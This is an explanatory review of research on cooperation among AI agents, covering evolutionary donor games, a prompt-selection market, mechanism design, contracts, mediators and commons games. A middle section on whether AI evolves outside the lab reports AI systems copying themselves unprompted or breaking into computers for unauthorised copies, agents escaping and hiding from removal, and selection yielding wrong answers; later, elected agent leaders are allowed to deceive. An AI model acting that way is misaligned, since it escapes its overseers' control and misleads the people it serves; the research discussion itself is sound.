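The strategy also penalizes justified refusals to donate. Under the norms theorists consider stable, an agent that gave nothing to a selfish partner should keep its good reputation. But this strategy gives the partner's low donation a positive weight in the average, which lowers the agent's reward further. The other tenth-generation Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print also give earlier donations in the chain a positive weight.

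Vallinder and Hughes report that strategies became more complex for all three models, and most for Claude, but some of the added complexity has no effect. One strategy raises donations in the last 14% of rounds, although the agent cannot know when those are. Another changes direction after round 15 of a game that lasts 12 rounds. The length of a strategy is therefore a poor measure of how much a lineage has learned.

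When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain to the recipient's last donation, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's temporary gains disappeared. They suggest that a longer chain may allow more complex norms, or may simply show a donor more of what the population is doing. The printed Claude strategies support the second explanation, since they average the chain and do not use it to judge whether a refusal was deserved. Setting the multiplier on gifts to 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 did not change the overall pattern.

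### Punishment that hardly anyone used

In another version, a donor could also punish the recipient by spending *x* units to destroy 2*x* of the recipient's. Claude's average final resources rose, Gemini's fell substantially and GPT-4o's changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, which destroyed much of their resources, while GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%.

Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in 7,200 encounters (five runs of ten generations, with two games of 72 encounters per generation). Four punishments could hardly have raised the average by themselves. The threat of punishment may have been enough, as it can be among people, and the new prompt also reminded each agent that others might punish it. But Claude's runs varied so widely that these five could also have averaged higher by chance. An experimenter could separate these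 explanations by keeping the reminder in the prompt but ignoring any punishment an agent orders.

### Newer models in other games

Apparently nobody has published a rerun of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest test uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write strategies for the game, following a method Willis and colleagues had used on older ones. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then converted them into computer programs.

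Twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, then competed. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring replaced others until a single attitude remained. With four agents of each attitude at the start, chance alone would let each attitude win a third of the time. These are the results of 500 runs with the plainest prompt:

| Model | Aggressive wins | Cooperative wins | Neutral wins |
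|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 49% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 53% | 45% |

The neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones, so under favourable conditions nearly every run for three of the models ended in a cooperative society. But when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong, aggressive strategies won between 52% and 77% of runs across all models and prompts. They would have won 67% by chance, so selection had little effect in either direction.

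Zúñiga Bolívar finds GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four models and contrasts it with GPT-4o, which came last in the donor game. This difference may be due more to the game than to the model's generation. When Willis and colleagues ran the Prisoner's Dilemma test on GPT-4o, its cooperative strategies also won 53% of runs with the plainest prompt.

Other recent results are less encouraging. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that newer models led to worse outcomes for society. That experiment lets strategies mutate, so the population keeps fluctuating and no strategy takes over permanently. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, as theory predicts for selfish players with no reputation to protect. This result does not show how the same models would behave in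 a donor game, where each donation is recorded.

In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, agents inherit an attitude unchanged, and the winning attitude spreads because of its payoffs or by luck. In the donor game, every newcomer rewrites what it inherits, so the population can also change through these rewrites.

### Selection or rewriting

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for the rise in cooperation among Claude agents. They may start out more generous, they may treat free riders in a way that helps generous agents survive, or newcomers may tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they read. The third would be a copying bias, like the one that changes stories as people retell them.

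The effect could be strong even without selection for generosity. Suppose the first generation gives 50%, the six survivors are chosen at random, and the six newcomers each give 4 percentage points more than the survivors' average. The population's average then rises by 2 points per generation, reaching 68% after nine handovers. Average holdings grow from 394 units to about 1,880, almost five times as much.

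The evidence from the donor game is mixed. In Claude's best run, the average share given rose by 4.35% a generation, and selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations. In GPT-4o's best run, the share fell by 1.65% a generation, and selection favoured generous agents in only two. That points to some selection, but Vallinder and Hughes observed that Claude's newcomers were frequently more generous than the survivors, and GPT-4o's were frequently less generous. Both patterns come from one run per model, chosen because it had the highest final score.

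They name this as an open problem and propose comparing the strategies that newcomers write while holding the rest of the population fixed. Another test would be to run the same game but choose the survivors at random. If Claude's donations still rose as fast, selection would not be needed to explain the rise. The experimenter would have to decide whether to change the prompt, because newcomers read there that the advice comes from the best performers and see those performers' scores, which may influence how they rewrite the advice. A run with Claude cost about $10 at the time.

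### A market in arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison in an experiment that uses a market instead of the donor game. The agents never deal with one another and have nothing to give.

Each population consisted of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, all of them got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. There were three conditions:

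- in the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units;
- in the token market, agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote, a token being a word or part of a word;
- in the neutral condition there was no money, and two randomly chosen agents dropped out each round.

In the two markets, an agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. Its replacement inherited the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, after a language model had rewritten it "with variation". In the neutral condition, the inherited prompt could come from any agent in the population. The agents had no information about the payment rules or the possibility of bankruptcy, received no feedback and had no memory. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about what the market rewarded, so neither it nor the agents could plan to exploit the rules.

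The two markets put the first agents under almost equal pressure. At 37% accuracy, an agent in the accuracy market lost an average of 215 units a round (0.63 × 500 − 100). An agent in the token market that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, agents needed 80% accuracy in the accuracy market and answers of no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

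Averaged over ten runs per condition, the populations changed as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise under neutral conditions was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. But if the true effect is close to 29 points, rewriting alone tends to make prompts longer and more careful, and a researcher who had run only the accuracy market would have credited the whole improvement to selection.

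Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, so selection did contribute to accuracy. It may have contributed more than the 27-point gap suggests, because the neutral condition gave a copying bias more opportunities to act, replacing two agents a round while the accuracy market replaced an average of only 0.74. Token use did not grow significantly more in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, so selection may not have caused the growth. In the token market, selection reduced both accuracy and length even though it worked against any copying bias.

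Family trees support this reading. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, although agents dropped out at almost the same rate.

### Traits that change together

The fall in accuracy is the most important result, because nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy fell because it is tied to response length. A language model is more likely to get a multiplication right if it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across the experiment's 1,751 agents and about as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from the markets.

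Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. If selection acts only on the first trait, the second still changes, by approximately

change in second trait = *k* × change in first trait,

where *k* is how much the second trait typically differs between individuals whose inherited first trait differs by one unit. In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 0.40 points for each additional token. In the token market it fell by only 0.18 points for each token lost, partly because accuracy could not drop far below the 10% it had reached.

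The agents' prompts show this process. Late in the accuracy market, agents had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market they had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", though nobody had written an instruction to be careless.

Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that penalising one behaviour may change another that is not penalised. Many companies try to reduce token use. However, most customers buying arithmetic would notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, so the danger is greater where customers cannot or do not check the work. The experiment shows that such evolution can happen but gives little evidence of how often it will, because it covers one model and one task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting prompt, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot.

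It also cannot show why Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, because the task, the model and the rewriting instruction were different, and the donor game's agents knew the rules and could reason about them.

### Do AI systems evolve outside the laboratory?

In both experiments, the researchers made sure that Lewontin's conditions held. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies will make these conditions hold for AI in general, much as Vallinder and Hughes later argued for language-model agents. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as kinship or reciprocity. Hendrycks expects these circumstances to be absent between humans and much more capable AI systems, so he expects selection to favor selfish systems.

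In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI differs from the typical case because developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow freely from rival systems, as people do in other kinds of cultural evolution. Most importantly, people decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the domestication of animals, which can select for obedience and a mild temper even when breeders compete fiercely. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they were to "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

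In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made the argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of the second. Parasites evolved there, as did parasites of parasites, without anyone selecting for them. Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Their main recommendation, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that humans keep complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

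In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers objections to comparing AI development with domestication. One objection is that no single breeder is in charge, since anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, and users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry replies that this was also true of medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without a common plan. A model that criminals select for its ability to attack computers is dangerous, but the danger comes from the criminals' intentions.

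A second objection is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to computers and money has many more ways to act against its owner's wishes.

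Pilgrim and colleagues' token market weakens a different part of the case for domestication. People had set every rule, which made it a breeder scenario, yet it produced agents that would be useless to a customer. Human selection favours good behaviour only if the people selecting can observe and reward it. However, the agents did not become selfish in Hendrycks's sense. They acquired no drive to survive or gain power, and the experimenters could have stopped the decline by adding a fine for wrong answers.

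The donor game is harder to classify. The experimenters controlled reproduction, as breeders do, but an agent's success depended on how the other agents treated it, as in an ecosystem. A company that decides which agents to keep may likewise control copying without controlling what succeeds.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, added the practical argument that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour in tests, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Müller et al. also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this behaviour did not result from evolution, but say that it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario.

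Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses copy themselves but do not adapt on their own, because they have no source of variation. To adapt, a self-copying agent would have to produce copies that differ in ways that are inherited and affect further copying. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment suggests that this requirement is easy to meet, because rewritten prompts supplied all the variation while the underlying model never changed.

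If such agents did escape, Müller and colleagues expect that attempts to remove them would select for those best at hiding, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He still thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon action will be needed than about what to do. Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should act on the worst outcome experts consider possible, without waiting for certainty.

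Regulators would still need to recognise when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but too vague to enforce. They propose that risk assessments examine the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, and that measurable thresholds determine when controls on copying begin.

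## Rules set by a designer

Controls on the copying of AI systems would be rules that people impose on a population from outside. Economists call the planning of such rules mechanism design. The designer takes the agents' goals as given and changes the game so that agents pursuing those goals produce a good result for the group. This requires powers that no agent inside the game has, such as forbidding an action, transferring payoffs between agents, or taxing everyone.

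### Social laws

In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered how to keep such robots from interfering with one another. No single programmer could plan for every encounter, and robots that negotiated whenever they met might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are restrictions that the designer sets before the agents act. Every programmer follows these laws and can assume that the others do too. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they never collide head-on and don't need to negotiate.

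A law that prevents collisions can still force robots to take long detours. On a square grid, Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law requires every robot to move constantly along one winding loop that passes through every square. It works even for robots that cannot sense each other, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot whose target is the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps. Their second law makes the rows and columns one-way roads, with traffic running right and left in alternate rows and down and up in alternate columns. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. This law requires robots to see the squares next to them, but it lets them take routes close to the shortest.

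Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these laws by hand. They proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. More than one law may work, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, choose among them by minimality and simplicity.

A social law could end the Prisoner's Dilemma by forbidding defection. But Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that the theory assumes agents obey, and some laws may be irrational to follow when agents have different designers. A law to keep to the right avoids this problem because it is also a convention, but a programmer who ignored a law against defecting would gain 0.5 with the payoffs used earlier. The designer of such a law therefore has to make defection impossible or reduce its payoff.

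### Contracts

Suppose that the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sign a binding contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount *t*. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5 + *t*, 1.5 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 1.5 − *t*, −0.5 + *t* | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 1.5 − *t*. If the other player defects, cooperating earns −0.5 + *t* and defecting earns 0. Cooperating earns more in both cases when *t* is above 0.5. With a *t* of 0.75, both players cooperate and neither has to pay. Selfish players will sign, because each gets 1 with the contract and 0 without it.

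Unlike a norm, a contract does not depend on volunteers to punish defectors, provided that someone outside the game can collect the payment.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extended this idea to Markov games. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that sets what each agent pays or receives for every combination of state and actions, and perhaps a fee for signing. The payments add up to zero. If any agent vetoes the proposal, the game goes ahead unchanged. If all accept, agents can still take any action, but the environment applies the payments automatically.

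Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that no agent would want to abandon at any point in the game. This excludes empty threats, such as threatening never to clean a river even if cleaning becomes profitable.

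The proof turns on what the proposer can get. Let *W*\* be the highest possible total, and *V*ⱼ what agent *j* would get without a contract. No agent accepts less than its *V*ⱼ, so the proposer can get at most

*W*\* − Σ *V*ⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other agents. The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that penalises every departure from the best joint behaviour and leaves each of the others with exactly *V*ⱼ. It therefore has a selfish reason to propose what is best for the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *W*\* is 2 and the other player would get 0 without a contract. The proposer can charge a signing fee of 1 and end up with 2, while the other player still has nothing.

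The theorem thus guarantees efficiency but not fairness. A designer can limit the payments to make the result fairer, though this may reduce the total payoff. Letting several agents propose would not be a safe remedy, because efficiency would no longer be guaranteed.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight reinforcement-learning agents in five games. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, agents paid the cleaner up to 0.2 points per piece of waste, while an apple was worth 1 point. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 points for each step of delay and each car in front of it lost 1, so the ambulance could gain by paying the cars to let it pass. A mutual promise to cooperate would not have worked here, because the drivers gained nothing by giving way unless somebody paid them.

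The agents found it hard to judge a contract before they had learned how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had them play under random contracts for the first nine tenths of training, then fixed how they played and trained them only to propose and accept contracts. In Clean Up, the traffic game and an apple-harvesting game, this generally produced at least as much total reward as a central controller trained to maximise it. The exception was the apple-harvesting game with only two agents, where they hardly got in each other's way and selfish agents without contracts did best. The controller is an imperfect benchmark, because the number of joint actions it must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents.

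In every game, the experimenters wrote the form of the contract, and the agents only chose a number. They did not have to discover that cleaning the river was worth paying for, which might be the hardest part in an unfamiliar world.

### Contracts between language models

Language models can write the terms of a contract themselves. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) had two agents, Gizmo and Glitch, negotiate over ore in the video game Minecraft. The agents agreed that Gizmo would mine iron worth 48 emeralds to it and Glitch would mine diamonds worth 30. A payment of 9 emeralds from Gizmo to Glitch would have left them equal, but Glitch got 11 by arguing that diamonds take more effort to mine. With the contract, the agents achieved the highest possible combined total, which selfish agents without a contract did not, though the experiments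 were preliminary.

*CoopEval* ran a larger test, with six language models in four social dilemmas. In one version, each agent proposed a contract, the group voted for one, and every agent could then accept or reject it. Payoffs were scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in the unchanged games, 0.80 with contracts, 0.59 with repeated play against the same partner, and 0.32 and 0.23 with the two reputation systems.

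The gains under contracts were uneven, with Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scoring 1.14 and GPT-4o scoring 0.45. A score above 1 is more than a model would get if all of them cooperated, so part of Gemini's score came at the expense of other models. Contracts also did not remove the bad equilibrium in this design, because an agent that expects the others to reject a contract and defect gains nothing by accepting it alone.

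A contract can only cover conduct that somebody can verify. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) had models play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a second choice, between high and low effort, that the contract could not cover. A program enforced the contracts the models agreed to. Models told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time under these contracts, but achieved the best joint outcome only about 40% of the time because they cut back on effort. Models told to maximise the group's payoff almost always achieved that outcome, even without a contract.

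Models given neither instruction achieved the best outcome in 9% of games without a contract, 87% with an enforced contract and 89% with a contract they knew nobody would enforce. For these models, reaching an agreement seems to have mattered more than enforcement. Enforcement made a large difference only for models told to be selfish, which achieved the best outcome in 10% of games under unenforced contracts.

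Huang and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can secure the highest total welfare if it cannot tell apart situations that call for different actions. But they assume that in some of these situations the best outcome is not an equilibrium under any available mechanism. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the open question is how often the assumption holds. They propose agents that care about the group as a remedy, but a single selfish agent can exploit the others and cause a collapse.

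The models did not always write a good contract, even when one was possible. In a version of the GovSim fishery, they set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain. The lake lasted 8.3 months on average instead of 6.2, but efficiency fell from 84% to 65%. When a contract was needlessly strict, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

### Mediators

A mediator is a program that acts for any agent that delegates its choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting. Either choice earns 0 against a defector and 1.5 against a player who cooperates independently. Against another delegator, delegating earns 1 and defecting earns 0.

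Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator together with the players who could delegate to it. With two players, it was enough for the mediator to maximise the total reward of those who delegated. The players delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only when both had delegated.

With three players, this mediator invites free riding. Suppose each player can put 1 point into a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among the three. If all contribute, each gains 1. If two delegate and the mediator contributes for both, they gain 1/3 each while the third player gains 4/3, so the third player prefers to stay out. The mediator can prevent this by contributing for a pair only 75% of the time. The outsider then expects

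0.75 × 4/3 = 1,

which is no more than it would get by joining.

Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to the mediator's training, requiring that agents not lose by delegating and that outsiders not gain by staying out. When acting for a pair, the mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time, close to the calculated figure. In groups of ten, the average reward was 0.83 with the constraints and almost 0 without them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

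A mediator that punishes agents for staying out by having delegators cooperate less also hurts the delegators. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mediator that aims to make some delegators better off without making any worse off, and does not use them to punish outsiders. If the mediator's information about agents' preferences is wrong, performance falls roughly to its level without a mediator.

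Language models also delegated in *CoopEval*, where mediators raised the average score to 0.70. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often did not delegate, even when delegating would have benefited them.

### Planners that learn

A designer may not know in advance which incentives will work. In adaptive mechanism design, a planner learns them while the agents learn to play. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planner that observes two players' actions and can give each player up to 3 points or take up to 3 away.

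Let *V* be the players' total payoff in the original game, θᵢ the number that determines how often player *i* cooperates, and Δθᵢ the change in that number at the player's next learning step. The planner's payments do not enter *V*, but they affect Δθᵢ. The planner therefore looks one step ahead and tries to increase

*V*(θ + Δθ) ≈ *V*(θ) + Σ Δθᵢ × ∂*V*/∂θᵢ.

The last factor is how much the total would rise if player *i* cooperated slightly more often, so the planner learns to reward changes in behaviour that help the group.

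In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation reached 98.7% with the planner, compared with 0.004% without it. The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to punishing defection, which was by then so rare that the planner hardly ever had to reward or punish anyone. But when Baumann and colleagues turned the planner off and let the players continue learning, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%, so the Prisoner's Dilemma needs a permanent planner. A temporary planner can establish cooperation that lasts as a convention, as in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation stayed at 99.6% after the planner was turned off.

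The planner also needs good information. When it had to estimate the effects of its payments from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61%, and the average payment was more than four times as large.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) gave a planner the power to tax. Four or ten agents with different skills gather materials, trade and build houses on a grid. They value income after tax and dislike labour. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner can observe trade but not skill, so it has to tax income, which agents can reduce by working less.

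*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this kind of training is unstable because a change in taxes alters what is best for the agents, whose new behaviour then alters which taxes are best. Zheng and colleagues first exposed the agents to random taxes, and let the planner start learning only once the agents could respond sensibly to many different rates.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's tax rates with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best rates for a simplified economy where everyone makes a single decision. In such an economy, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the grid world with four agents, it improved on the Saez tax by 8% when its goal was average welfare with extra weight for the poor, and by 12% when its goal was equality multiplied by productivity, even though the agents learned ways to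 lower their tax bills. An earlier version of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), found 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than in an untaxed market. Whether this trade-off is good depends on the goal, which the experimenters chose. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

### When agents may refuse

These designs require different powers, and they give agents different ways out:

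| Design | What the designer must observe | What the designer must enforce | Whose welfare it maximises | If agents may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social law | The agents' abilities and possible goals, in advance | Obedience | The designer decides | The law lasts only where breaking it brings no gain |
| Contract | Who departed from the agreed behaviour | Payments | The whole group's, though the proposer may keep the gain | One veto restores the original game |
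| Mediator | What its clients see and, in training, everyone's rewards | Its clients' actions | Its clients', within the constraints | Outsiders play for themselves |
| Adaptive planner | The players' actions and how they learn | Rewards and fines | All players' | The model does not allow it |
| AI Economist | Incomes and trades | Taxes | All agents', by a chosen measure | Agents cannot leave, but can work less or avoid tax |

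A right to refuse can protect an agent that the designer would otherwise sacrifice. Ivanov and colleagues changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual defection earns each player 1, mutual cooperation earns each 2, and the second player can also accept 0 so that the first gets 5. A mediator that maximises the total payoff would choose this sacrifice, because it yields 5 in total and cooperation yields 4. The second player therefore refused to delegate, and both players defected. A mediator constrained to make delegating worthwhile chose cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%, which gave the second player about 1.2, slightly more than the 1 from mutual defection.

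Agents' ability to refuse also limits what a mediator can achieve. In a ten-turn version of the common-pot game with three players, the constrained mediator's clients earned 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1 when they could leave after any turn, and 0.99 when they had to commit for the whole game. Huang and colleagues restricted refusal further in their fishery, where a majority vote was enough to adopt a contract, so an enforced contract could bind agents that had voted against it.

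All of this assumes a designer who has enough control over the environment and wants to use it well. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that either can be taken for granted. It asks students to consider social media companies, which set the rules on their platforms but may not want the rules that best promote cooperation. Agents with different owners may have no common authority.

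## Institutions that agents choose or write

A group with no outside authority may still be able to write its own rules. Many theorists used to treat the users of a pasture or fishery as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who could not change the game, and concluded that only a government could save the resource. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom (2010) replies that investigators keep prisoners apart on purpose, while fishers can talk to one another and change their rules.

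Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find a small set with enough detail to compare. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take, and no government managed any of them. Among irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 that farmers ran themselves performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems. The pessimistic prediction did hold where users did not know one another and could not communicate.

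Ostrom then looked for specific rules that the successful groups had in common, and gave up. The cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do with it, and the ones that worked varied from place to place. The groups that lasted did share some more general features, which she called design principles. A short table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, lists eight:

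| Principle | What it means in a fishery |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which waters belong to the fishery and who may fish there |
| Benefits in proportion to burdens | Catch limits suit local conditions and reflect what each fisher contributes |
| Collective choice | Most fishers can take part in changing the rules |
| Monitoring | The people who check catches are fishers or answer to them |
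| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones |
| Conflict resolution | Fishers can settle disputes quickly and at little expense |
| Right to organise | The government does not challenge the fishers' own rules |
| Nested organisation | In a larger system, local groups belong to wider ones |

Experiments with language models have mostly tested collective choice and sanctions. Software usually does the monitoring by telling every agent what the others took, and the simulated groups have no government or wider organisation above them.

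### Talk without enforcement

In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues let agents talk once a month but gave them no way to make an agreement binding. Each model played 15 runs across the lake, pasture and river scenarios. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for a full year in 8 runs (53%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4 Turbo with 6, Qwen-110B with 3 and GPT-4 with 1. Most of the others used up the resource in the first month. All these models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the figures are a historical baseline.

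When Piatti and colleagues prevented the four best models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit that the resource could sustain. They rarely punished anyone, even verbally, and only about 1% of their remarks were excuses or rebukes.

Agreements of this kind were vulnerable to outsiders. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle down for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Persuasion sometimes restrained the fifth agent. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others discussed this.

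Piatti and colleagues blame most failures on poor foresight. When asked to choose a catch on their own, the models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Groups survived four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The warning was based on a principle from moral philosophy, that one should ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But it also stated the sustainable limit, so it may have helped as much by sparing the agents the calculation as by prompting moral reasoning.

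### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Its simulation, SanctSim, adapts a 2006 experiment in which people increasingly moved to a group with sanctions even if they had first preferred one without.

Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of the two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 away. The agents cannot talk, and their labels change every round, so they can punish a low contribution but cannot recognize the agent who made it in later rounds.

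Suppose that all seven agents join the sanctioning group and one contributes nothing. It keeps its 20 tokens and loses only its share of what they would have produced, which is 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6, so it comes out 15.4 tokens ahead. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18, which is more than it gained. But each agent has a reason to be a second-order free rider, who leaves the punishing to the others.

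| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
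| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did, but people punished more than they rewarded and every model did the reverse. Rewards have an advantage in this game because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But Llama's groups had almost no free riders, so their success does not show that rewards could restore cooperation after it had broken down.

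The reasoning models in the paper's title, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less on average than the other models. One of them, o1-mini, gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. In one explanation, it reasoned that nothing in the sanction-free group enforced cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

It is less clear that reasoning caused the difference. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, two of the five versions had only a single run, and o3-mini at its medium setting never contributed so little. Rehm later ran a better test by comparing the same models with and without extended reasoning in a fishery where agents could make laws. Five of the eight models did better with reasoning. But the two games have different incentives. In SanctSim, an agent always earns more in a given round by contributing less if nobody sanctions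 it, whereas an agent in Rehm's fishery starves if the group fails.

### Electing a leader

A group can also let one member set its policy. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In most simulations, eight agents share a resource for up to six rounds, and four of them are candidates. Each round, every candidate writes a policy, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. The leader then opens the discussion and reports on the harvest, and only the leader has the true figures. In half the simulations, the prompts allow agents to deceive. The leader cannot give orders, so each agent still decides its own catch.

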